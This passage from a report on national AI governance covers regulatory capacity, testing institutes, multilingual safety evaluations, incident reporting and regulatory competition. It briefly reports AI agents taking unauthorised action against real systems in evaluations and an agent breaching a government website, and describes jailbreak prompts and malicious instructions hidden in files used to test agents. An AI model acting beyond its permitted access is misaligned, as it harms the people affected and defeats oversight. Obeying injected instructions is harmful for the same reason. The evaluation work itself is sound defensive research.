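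There is no obvious relationship between the score and the number of binding provisions. Japan has the highest score and no binding provisions, while Brazil has a low score and the most provisions. The score includes points for having AI laws and AI regulators, which should have strengthened any correlation. Thirteen states are too few for statistical analysis, and a count of provisions is a crude measure of law. Still, it would be hard to argue that Japan has no binding rules because it lacks the resources to write them.

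Capacity probably matters more once a law exists. The researchers recorded which powers a public body has on paper but could not see whether it has the staff to use them. A poor state could pass a demanding law and then barely enforce it. Legislators who foresee this may not pass it at all, so the table does not rule out capacity as a cause of weak rules in Kenya or Nigeria.

### Reach over foreign developers

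States that do not control the companies training frontier models find it harder to enforce rules than to write them. The EU and South Korea have both written duties for developers of powerful models, wherever those developers are based. But a developer that refuses to comply can leave a small market without losing much revenue, and in a large market it can ask its own government for help.

Bans on uses of AI outnumber bans on capabilities by almost four to one. This fits well with the explanation that these states cannot enforce rules against developers abroad, since local police can enforce a ban on a use but not a ban on a capability.

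The rules are also weak for organisations within the state's jurisdiction, such as banks, hospitals and ministries, and limited reach doesn't explain this. On testing, 43 provisions apply to deployers and 40 to the companies that provide models or products, and nearly all are advisory for both groups. If reach were the main obstacle, the deployers' duties should be mostly binding and the providers' mostly advisory. Of the six binding provisions on testing, only South Korea's might apply to a private deployer. General law fills some of this gap, as it does for the discriminating lender, but it rarely requires anyone to test a model in advance.

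### Old regulators with old mandates

The survey lists 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Governments created 31 of them for that purpose. Another 84 are older bodies that later received a formal AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies whose work involves AI but who have no such mandate.

Nigeria shows the problem with relying on older mandates. Its only entry in the survey is a bill on the digital economy and electronic government. On 9 July 2026 ThisDay ran the headline *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), but the researchers still found the bill in committee when they closed their search on 30 July. Meanwhile, the country had a data protection law from 2023. In allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), an opinion piece from June, Godwin Agaba Ochube argues that this law governs what happens to personal data and not what AI systems do with it. A biased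 credit model could therefore handle every record lawfully and still wrongly reject applicants. Ochube adds that Nigeria's deposit insurer has flagged algorithmic bias as a risk to financial stability.

But older regulators also give existing rules much of their force. Only four of the 31 purpose-built AI bodies have enforcement powers, and one of the four is a Kenyan office that existed only in a bill. Financial supervisors already have power over the firms that receive their guidance. Schwab and colleagues class 55 provisions as enforceable guidance, and fifteen of these come from four financial-sector documents. A bank that ignores the Emirati central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency only recommended that companies disclose their use of AI, but according to one expert, chatbots on commercial websites there now identify themselves as AI.

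Relying on old mandates leaves gaps in coverage. A financial supervisor can instruct only the firms it licenses, and a duty written for fraud applies only when there is fraud, even if an AI model has failed badly in some other way. These limits explain which gaps exist, but they are a weaker explanation for why the gaps remain, because a legislature can widen a regulator's mandate with an amendment, and most of these legislatures have not done so.

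### Access and investment before rules

Many governments appear to have decided that the drawbacks of strict rules outweigh the benefits. Chatham House argues that middle powers are less willing to govern AI strictly because they worry about access to frontier technology, and that many developing countries put access to computing power and data ahead of regulation. It notes that the UK government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's requirements for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, because they worried about competitiveness. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada prefers sector-by-sector rules because it prioritises commercialisation.

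Kenya is the best-documented recent case. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have created an AI commissioner with powers to register and audit AI systems, an authority to set standards and run supervised trials, and an advisory committee. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the bill provided for fines of up to 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or a percentage of turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as harmful deepfakes. In October the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill, arguing that the penalties and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that by early December the committee was recommending that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national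 policy before legislating.

The committee's worry was reasonable. Ngugi describes a sector of start-ups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education. A Kenyan regulator could reach these companies most easily. A fine of $40,000 would be negligible to a frontier developer but could close a firm in Nairobi, though setting fines as a percentage of turnover would narrow the difference. Limited reach and economic priorities therefore reinforce each other. When the most powerful companies are abroad, a strict law falls mainly on domestic firms, while much of the risk comes from models they didn't build.

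Limited capacity may also have played a part, since the bill called for three new public bodies and Kenya had the lowest score in the sample. But the committee's reported reason was neither limited capacity nor fear that neighbouring countries would undercut Kenya.

Some laws have stalled for reasons other than investment. Chile's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2024. Academics, civil society and business all opposed the government's revised text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not backed the bill. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 and had nothing else that met the survey's criteria.

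Contrary to the simple version of the argument, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted general AI laws with more demanding duties on providers than anything proposed by richer states outside the EU. One possible explanation is that countries with little AI industry have little to lose. Another is that drafting a law is easy, and opposition arrives when a bill gets close to a vote. None of the four bills had passed by the end of July, which somewhat favours the second explanation.

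Leicht's less flattering explanation, in *The Awareness Gap*, is that governments outside the United States and China underestimate how fast AI is advancing. His main example is the Biden administration's plan to sort countries into tiers for the export of advanced chips. He thought it should have alarmed governments in the lower tiers, but it drew almost no high-level reaction before the Trump administration dropped it. If he is right, some of what looks like a choice is a mistake. But the essay appears to date from 2025, and politicians have since heard much more about AI. A better-informed government would not necessarily regulate more, either, and Leicht himself would like it to spend its effort elsewhere.

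### Steering the models or preparing for them

In a later essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that states without frontier developers should stop trying to influence how frontier models are built. He criticizes AI safety advocates who hope to use such states to influence the United States and China through domestic law, diplomatic pressure or a treaty.

Leicht argues that a condition for selling in Europe is in effect a rule about development if it requires a different model, because developers won't build a separate model for each market. He says the United States will treat it that way, even though some of those advocates would reply that a law like the EU's only sets conditions for selling in Europe. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is an effective way to implement the Act, but he is less sure what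 will happen when a requirement becomes expensive. A developer can then turn to the American government for help, and he expects European governments, fearing retaliation, to be selective about which disputes they pursue.

Leicht also thinks the conditions that once favoured such laws have gone, and that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." Europe's data protection rules took hold while mid-level officials handled the subject and few politicians were watching, whereas AI is now a matter of national strategy everywhere.

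He thinks trying anyway has drawbacks. It uses up a country's limited influence over Washington for the benefit of the whole world, which is hard to justify to voters. It also lets American opponents of AI regulation call that regulation a foreign import. And the people who work on it could be doing something more useful.

He argues that these governments should help their own countries cope with AI built elsewhere. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare, so governments should invest in defences against misuse. They should plan for the possibility that income moves from local workers to American AI companies that they can't easily tax. They should also prepare well enough that they don't lash out in desperation, for instance by cutting off the supply of chip-making equipment. Leicht and Ball (2026) add a more hopeful argument in *The Race Worth Winning*,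 that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Schwab and colleagues answer that these states have already made much of the shift Leicht recommends. Most of their rules concern public purchasing, online platforms, banks and the use of AI in government. They are right about what the rules cover, but the rules on use are also mostly advisory, so the shift has produced little binding protection so far.

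They argue more convincingly that governments could repair many of these rules at home, without waiting for an international agreement about which capabilities to forbid. Legislators could add a means of detecting violations to bans that lack one, and have accredited outsiders check the evaluations that rules require. The financial free zone in Dubai has done something like this. Its 2023 data protection rules restricted the commercial use of certain autonomous systems, and in 2026 it added a scheme for accredited bodies to certify that such systems comply. Legislators could also give testing institutes, most of which can only advise, some power to act on their findings.

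Requiring a local bank or ministry to submit to outside checks needs nothing from abroad, but the last of these repairs, letting a British institute restrict an American model, is open to Leicht's objection. The institute tests models that developers choose to submit, and they might submit fewer if a bad result could shut them out of the market. So the two positions are compatible for a large share of the gaps and conflict mainly over duties on foreign developers. Experience with the EU's rules will be the best test of that conflict, but the EU had barely begun to apply its duties on general-purpose models when the survey closed.

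Leicht's alternative is also incomplete, because better defences limit the damage a dangerous model can do without making the model less dangerous. A government that can't staff a regulator may struggle to staff a cyber-defence agency. In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he said that by default most countries without their own frontier models will take on all the risk and get little of the benefit. That makes preparation more urgent, but it is also a reason not to give up too quickly on influencing the source of the risk.

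### Capacity, choice and coordination

States' lack of capacity explains less of the absence of AI laws than one might expect from the gap between public and private budgets. It better explains why enforcement is weak and why states depend on developers' own test results. In the poorest states in the sample, it may also discourage governments from legislating at all.

Choice explains more of the weakness. Japan prefers guidance, Canada prioritises commercialisation, and the Kenyan committee decided that a strict law would hurt local firms more than it would help. Some of these decisions may be wrong, particularly if Leicht is right that governments underestimate AI, but each country could have decided differently on its own.

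A weakness in national rules is a coordination failure only if no actor can do better by changing course alone. If a government would benefit from adding a detection mechanism to its own ban, the mechanism is missing because of an oversight or domestic politics. The more of these gaps Schwab and colleagues are right about, the less of this weakness is due to coordination failure.

Coordination may well be the obstacle in some cases, though the survey can't confirm this because it records texts and not motives. Duties on foreign developers are the clearest candidate. A developer might leave one small market rather than change a model, but would find it much harder to leave fifteen at once, so states that all want such a duty may each be waiting for others to join them. Fear of losing investment can create the same problem when a government's decision depends on what its rivals do. Even Leicht's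 programme is vulnerable to coordination failure, because he expects defences against misuse to benefit other countries too, which gives each country a reason to let others pay for them.

Switzerland may already be relying on the EU. It has no binding provisions of its own, and the experts who reviewed the survey attribute this to the EU AI Act's reach beyond the Union's borders. This could be a sensible way for a small country to save effort, and it places little burden on the EU. But Switzerland has no vote on the Act, and if the EU weakened its rules, Swiss users could lose protection too.

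## Testing models and recording incidents

Most national safeguards mainly protect the country that adopts them, but knowledge about a model is useful in the many countries where people use it. If a laboratory in London finds that a model gives real help with building a weapon, the finding also applies in Peru, and Peru can read the report without leaving Britain worse off. Economists call such knowledge a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone. Records of AI failures are a public good for the same reasons. Each state is therefore tempted to wait for another to pay for testing models and recording incidents.

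### One test suite and twenty states

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $10 million, and twenty states each value the results at $2 million. A state that pays alone loses $8 million, so none does, although the results are worth $40 million to the twenty together. If they all split the bill, each would pay $0.5 million and gain $1.5 million overall. But a state that expects the other nineteen to pay anyway would gain the full $2 million by contributing nothing.

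This is a free-riding game, except that one suite is enough for everybody. If five states split the cost, they would break even, and if six did, each would gain about $0.33 million. Six states could therefore pay for a suite that benefits all twenty, but every state would rather be one of the fourteen that don't pay.

If one of the twenty states has enough at stake to value the results at $12 million, it will stop waiting and buy the suite on its own, and the rest can read what it publishes. Governments test AI in roughly this way today, with a few paying for most of the work. The drawback is that whoever pays also chooses what to test and how much to publish.

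### Who tests, and what they can see

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best-known government tester. According to Schwab and colleagues, it measures what frontier models can do, tries to provoke harmful behaviour, checks whether the safeguards hold, and estimates how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. It has no statutory mandate and depends on developers for access to their models.

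That access can be very good. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) notes that the institute received Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills that most governments could not use, and published an evaluation of its performance in simulated cyberattacks in April 2026. In July the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten of its own evaluation runs. Anyone planning to run such agents can learn from this disclosure without paying for the tests.

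The institutes hold some findings back. In a paper for the institutes' international network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive test data on weapons and hacking, and details of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The paper is summarised in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which inflates those models' scores. So a state outside the group of trusted institutes can't count on seeing the most worrying results, which are the least public.

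Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have a testing institute, and only the European Union's AI Office can act on what it finds. None of the eleven is in Latin America, Africa or the Middle East. Schwab and colleagues don't count Kenya's institute, which belongs to the international network.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. None had a permanent facility with its own computing power, a standing team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but no public record shows that it has the computing power. The projects that measured models' abilities had no documented access to closed models before release, so their findings came too late to affect developers' release decisions.

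### The international network

The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, nor is any country in Latin America or the Middle East.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. In Seoul in July 2026, the network released its first best-practice guidance, NAAIMES (2026), for independent organisations that test other people's models. It covers how to choose benchmarks,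 how to make two evaluations comparable and how to draw out a model's full ability. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

Shared test results are worth little without common methods. In a pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same three public benchmarks. The network reported that the teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. Such choices can change a score, so an institute that doesn't know them can't tell whether two results really disagree. Because the institutes are choosing a common standard, each has its own reasons to comply once they agree.

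### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 to test whether models stay safe in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The testers began with 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members of the network then produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages received only part of the set.

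Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with the prompts and had a third model judge whether each answer was safe and relevant. People fluent in each language then reviewed the answers, and their judgment overrode the third model's when they disagreed. The report doesn't show which model received which scores.

On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, generally within 10 to 15 percent. The models were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half acceptably. However, the models did worse in English than in other languages on privacy, so a government can't estimate safety in its own language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score.

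The machine judge was a poor substitute for human reviewers in several languages. It disagreed with them on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Often the model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient. Some answers were too incoherent to assess. For example, when asked in Telugu about a family in Yokohama, one model switched to English and explained where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

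These figures are rough. Each language had a single full run and few reviewers, and both models date from 2024. The translations may also have made some prompts harder to understand. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a test of AI agents into ten languages. They attributed 55 percent of the performance gap to the models themselves and found translation faults in only 6.4 percent of cases, which they treat as a minimum. This offers some reassurance about translation, but their test measured competence rather than safety, so it supports the Singapore results only indirectly.

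The network's next exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks for each model in each of nine languages. Some tasks included an explicit request to do something harmful, and others included a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read.

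| | Conversation exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Average share of safe results, better model | 85% | about 46% |
| Average share of safe results, weaker model | 74% | about 23% |
| Highest disagreement between a machine judge and people | 19% | 41% |

The models and tasks were different, so the table can't show how much safety a model loses when it becomes an agent. The agent scores also mix dangerous behavior with incompetence, because the testers counted it as a failure when an agent refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, failed to operate its tools. The disagreement between judges is more worrying, because it was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If testers replaced human reviewers with a cheap automatic judge, their results would be least reliable in these languages, which already get the least attention.

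### What a British test leaves out

If Britain has already checked whether a model helps people make nerve agents, a second check in Ghana would add little, since the chemistry is the same in both countries, and Ghana's money would do more good elsewhere. Free-riding on such checks is efficient, provided that somebody pays for them and publishes the results.

The minister's argument is weaker for dangers that depend on language or local conditions. In Kiswahili, the two models in the Singapore exercise differed by as much as 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them on English results could miss a gap that size. Crime also varies from place to place, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, covering crimes such as phishing and impersonation, because the public test sets contained little it could use.

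Testing a model also gives little information about the product that a hospital or tax office builds on it with its own data and instructions. For this reason, Singapore's institute has written separate advice on testing whole systems. A country that relies on British results has no say over which models Britain tests or whether it keeps publishing the results.

States that rely on Britain can therefore still face the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose adding Kiswahili to the British suite would cost $1.5 million and be worth $0.5 million to each of six East African states. It would be worth $3 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. Japan can afford to test in Japanese by itself, but Kiswahili speakers are spread over several poorer countries, so they need cooperation or an outside donor.

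### Dividing the work

Dividing tests by language suits the institutes because each has its own reasons to care about the languages its citizens speak, so it is less tempted to leave the work to others. Dividing them by type of risk avoids more duplication. The network has also tried this: in the agent exercise, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks, and Britain led those on hacking. When institutes divide the work, they may all end up relying on one institute's mistake. Repeating some of the tests is a check that takes little work. In the language exercise, Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

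Adan and colleagues examined who did what in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya moved from reviewing Kiswahili answers in the language exercise to designing tasks in the agent exercise, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the scoring. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three. Poverty can't fully explain this, since Canada is rich. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a different role.

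Adan and colleagues argue that countries in Kenya's position take part without gaining control. They want every participant to lead on at least one kind of harm, including how to score it, to have direct access to models and computing power, and to be free to publish separately. They find that independence follows control of infrastructure, but acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Not every institute needs its own computers to do useful work, but the public record shows no right for Kenya to reuse the tools or rerun its own tasks after the exercise. Because developers keep updating their models, a right to repeat the test would be valuable, and the lead institutes would give up little by granting it.

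Regional testing centres could go further, and for language tests they may need less hardware than governments assume. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips for its study of speech recognition in African languages. A South African team with no outside funding used university machines and rented cloud services to measure how well models recognise sentiment in local languages, although its reliance on volunteers limited the scale. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans but had no part in designing or analysing the evaluation. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority, which chips wouldn't provide.

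A centre serving several countries would mainly need permanent staff, funding for more than one project at a time, and lasting access to models. Testing frontier agents would cost more than these small studies, but in the Kiswahili example each of six states would pay only $0.25 million, half of what the results are worth to it.

### Incidents that nobody adds up

Tests don't catch every fault, so governments also need to learn from what goes wrong when models are in use. Suppose a model sometimes misstates drug doses in one language, and pharmacists in each of twelve countries catch three errors before anyone is hurt. No country has had a serious incident, and three errors look like ordinary carelessness, but all thirty-six together would point to the model. Finding that pattern requires recording near misses, describing them the same way in every country and combining the reports.

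Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. They found that none has a binding duty to report near misses, or a public body whose job is to combine reports across providers and models. Ten have no duty of their own to report even serious AI incidents, though EU law covers France and Germany. Of the rules surveyed, only the EU's already require model providers to report incidents.

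Existing duties to report AI incidents differ between jurisdictions and leave gaps. California's frontier AI law, like the EU's AI Act, requires developers to report incidents, but it uses categories, such as "critical safety incident", that have no direct counterpart in the EU law. Several countries route AI incidents through older channels for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime, so a dosing error by an AI system that involves none of these may not have to be reported through them.

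Deadlines vary as well. Indian guidelines allow six hours to report certain cyber incidents, and a Brazilian rule gives courts 72 hours to report failures of generative AI. Many other provisions specify only "promptly" or set no deadline. South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial firms calls for a report even when staff only fear that a major incident may occur.

Incident reporting also has a free-riding problem. A hospital that reports a near miss uses staff time and risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to other hospitals using the same model. Even a well-run hospital therefore has reason to fix the error without reporting it.

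### Counting from the news

Because official reporting is patchy, researchers rely largely on journalism. The AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database's editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, bringing the highest entry number to 1,618. They had added 108 in the three months to January.

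The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 events in mid-November 2026, up from about 17,629 when its newest entry was from mid-September. The monitor is more than ten times the size of the database, mainly because software compiles it from news stories and because it includes hazards, meaning harms that might happen. Recent entries include a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next fifteen years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components, neither of which would help a regulator find a faulty model.

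Neither count can show how often AI causes harm, because nobody knows how many times people used it without trouble. The counts also can't be used to rank countries. At least fifteen of the database's 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that election deepfakes there prompted a search through older local reporting. A similar search in another small country might find just as many incidents, but that country will look safe until someone does one.

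Rising totals are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect more harm, more use of AI, more press interest or more work by editors, who often add events years after they happened. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Classifying the reports introduces further errors. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify the database's entries because human review has become increasingly impractical. If those models handle some languages as poorly as the judges in the network's exercises did, they will misclassify some of the reports that are hardest to find elsewhere.

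### A common form, and someone to read it

A shared reporting format would make official records much easier to combine. The OECD's definition of a serious incident is a reasonable starting point, but the form would also need to cover near misses. It should record the model and version, the language, what the system was doing and how someone noticed the fault. If the reports in the dosing example left out the model's name, the twelve countries could pool them all and still not find the cause.

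States can start using such a form without a treaty, and it becomes more useful to each of them as more adopt it. But they need to give people a reason to fill it in. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database that people can report to without the threat of penalties. This makes sense for near misses, where the aim is to learn. However, a company may not report a death or a major breach unless hiding it would hurt the company more than disclosing it. Both kinds of report could use the same form under different legal rules.

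More governments may soon impose similar duties. A machine-written summary in the OECD's monitor says Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator with the power to require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June 2026.

Someone must then compare the reports. Financial regulators require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, but Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in the AI rules they surveyed. Chatham House proposes strengthening the institutes' network so that its members can share information about threats and support rapid response teams across borders, while acknowledging that the network "is not designed for political action". A stronger network would help most in a sudden crisis, such as a wave of cyberattacks. Finding a fault that emerges slowly, like the dosing errors, would require permanent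 staff to read routine reports from many countries, including those without a testing institute.

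## Competition for investment and differences between national rules

A government that learns of a fault in a foreign model still needs a way to make the developer fix it, usually a legal rule. Commentators often use "race to the bottom" to describe two separate reasons why such rules fail. One is undercutting, in which states weaken their rules, or never write them, to attract companies that would otherwise go elsewhere. The other is fragmentation, in which states keep their rules, which may all be strict, but the rules differ so much that no company finds it worth adapting to any of them.

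The remedies for undercutting and fragmentation can work against each other. A minimum standard is needed to limit undercutting. Fragmentation can be solved with rules that a single product can satisfy everywhere, and a common rule as weak as the weakest existing one would achieve that.

### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game that a state and a company play in four steps.

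1. The state decides whether to regulate. It may decline because the harms look small, because enforcement would cost too much or because companies have captured the government, meaning that it serves their interests over the public's.
2. If there is a rule, the company decides whether to comply or evade.
3. If the company evades, the state either steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion.
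4. The company decides whether to stay in the market or leave.

A country can therefore end up with no rule, a rule that all companies obey, a rule that some obey and others ignore, or no access to the product.

A hypothetical example shows how the size of a market affects the result. Suppose a market is worth $5 million a year to a company, and complying with the state's AI rule costs $8 million a year. The expected penalty for evasion (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is $2 million. The company would lose $3 million by complying and gain $3 million by evading, so it evades. If the state raises the expected penalty to $12 million, the company would lose $7 million by evading, so it leaves the market.

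| Company's gain ($ million) | Comply | Evade | Leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, expected penalty 2 | −3 | 3 | 0 | Evades |
| One state, expected penalty 12 | −3 | −7 | 0 | Leaves |
| Ten states, ten different rules, penalty 2 in each | −30 | 30 | 0 | Evades |
| Ten states, one shared rule, penalty 2 in each | 42 | 30 | 0 | Complies |

In the last row, one version of the product satisfies all ten states, so the company pays the 8 once and earns 50. No state has raised its penalty. Five states would be enough to make the company comply, since compliance would then net 17 and evasion 15. If the expected penalty in each state were 12, two states would be enough.

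This result depends on the company having to spend the 8 only once when the laws are identical. If it had to spend the 8 again in every country, for example on local paperwork, ten identical laws would work no better than ten different ones.

The state's payoffs help explain why it might tolerate evasion. Suppose the product brings residents $6 million in benefits and its faults cause them $4 million in harm. Residents are $2 million better off with the faulty product than without it, so the state's threat to drive it out isn't believable. The threat would be believable if the harm were $7 million. A legislature that expects to tolerate evasion may not pass a law at all, and to an outside observer that looks the same as undercutting.

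### Four outcomes for the world

When several states set their own rules, companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means using differences between countries' rules to avoid the stricter ones. They may move their operations or play governments off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes.

Countries may keep separate rules and accept some evasion. This works well when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from selling the same product everywhere. If the differences become expensive, governments may harmonise their rules through treaties, joint rule-making or mutual recognition, in which each state accepts products or tests that another has approved. Competition authorities partly harmonised their merger reviews because a single country could block a large international merger.

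A third possibility is that one powerful jurisdiction sets the standard for everyone. This is called the Brussels effect when European Union rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. For example, Apple switched to USB-C charging ports worldwide after an EU mandate. Finally, countries may insist on fully separate regimes despite the drawbacks, so that companies must build a different product for each country or stay out. China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems are already a step in this direction.

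Lancieri and colleagues expect what they call strategic fragmentation, in which countries keep control over matters such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where the benefits are clear. In their full article, *AI regulation* (2025), they add that harmonisation is most likely within clubs of countries with similar interests. Their model is better at classifying outcomes than at predicting them, because it doesn't estimate what compliance, evasion or withdrawal would cost.

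### Delay in Brussels

The European Union is the closest example of many states sharing one set of AI rules. Its AI Act applies in all 27 member states, which together have 450 million consumers (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*), a market few companies would readily give up.

The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU has postponed some of the most demanding ones. Duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026, but in mid-2026 an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved them to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028.

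The official explanation is administrative. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. They published the first, on quality management, only in October 2026. Chatham House gives a more political explanation, in which industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth moved the EU from safety towards competitiveness.

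Both explanations are probably right, and only the second involves undercutting. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding but is just as unhappy with the Omnibus, which she says mostly bought time. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the Omnibus simplified duties for smaller organisations but also extended restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. A government that only wanted to attract companies wouldn't have added those restrictions, but they cost most developers very little, while the duties that the EU postponed are expensive.

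Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models has been gentle so far. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the AI Office, the EU body responsible, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and will use its formal powers where discussions aren't enough. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for these models. It points companies to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would. In a September briefing, Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, said many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear.

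The law allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. But the expected penalty also depends on how likely the EU is to impose a fine, and nobody outside the AI Office can estimate that yet. A large shared market therefore doesn't guarantee the result in the last row of the table.

### Whether Europe's rules travel

EU rules can spread because other governments copy them or because companies apply them everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected both to happen for parts of the EU's AI regime.

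Few governments have copied the EU's AI rules. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that Peru has passed laws similar to the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", and that many governments that might have followed the EU have turned away from hard regulation or towards deals with the United States and China.

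South Korea has gone furthest in writing comparable duties for developers, but its law covers different models. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. Korea sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and covers only models that are also state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would face the EU's extra duties and none of Korea's. Singapore's framework defines its scope by type of output instead of compute, so it covers a small image generator but could miss a very capable model that doesn't generate content.

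It is less clear whether companies will apply EU rules everywhere. In an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Christoph argues that companies can split AI compliance by market. Europe's data protection law spread because firms had to rebuild their databases and consent systems to meet it, and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. With AI, a company can use the same model in every country and change the documents that accompany it. For example, a developer can give European customers a full risk assessment and other customers the minimum, at little extra cost.

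Iradukunda (2025), by contrast, argues that the EU's code of practice becomes a worldwide baseline for companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising models for each market is expensive.

The two disagree less than it seems. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model itself to meet European requirements, provided the EU specifies them early enough. Whether European rules help people elsewhere therefore depends on the safeguard. If a developer retrains a model so that it no longer helps with weapons, users in Peru get the safer model too, but test reports and incident notices are easy to keep within Europe. Peru could therefore benefit from European safety work without being able to check it.

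Filters between the model and the user are an intermediate case, and one developer has shown that it can switch them on country by country.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI. Users of X, a social network with the same owner, can ask it to edit pictures, and in late 2025 and early 2026 people used it to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated that figure from a sample, so it is an estimate rather than a minimum. Governments and the company acted within weeks.

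| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | xAI | Limited image generation to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
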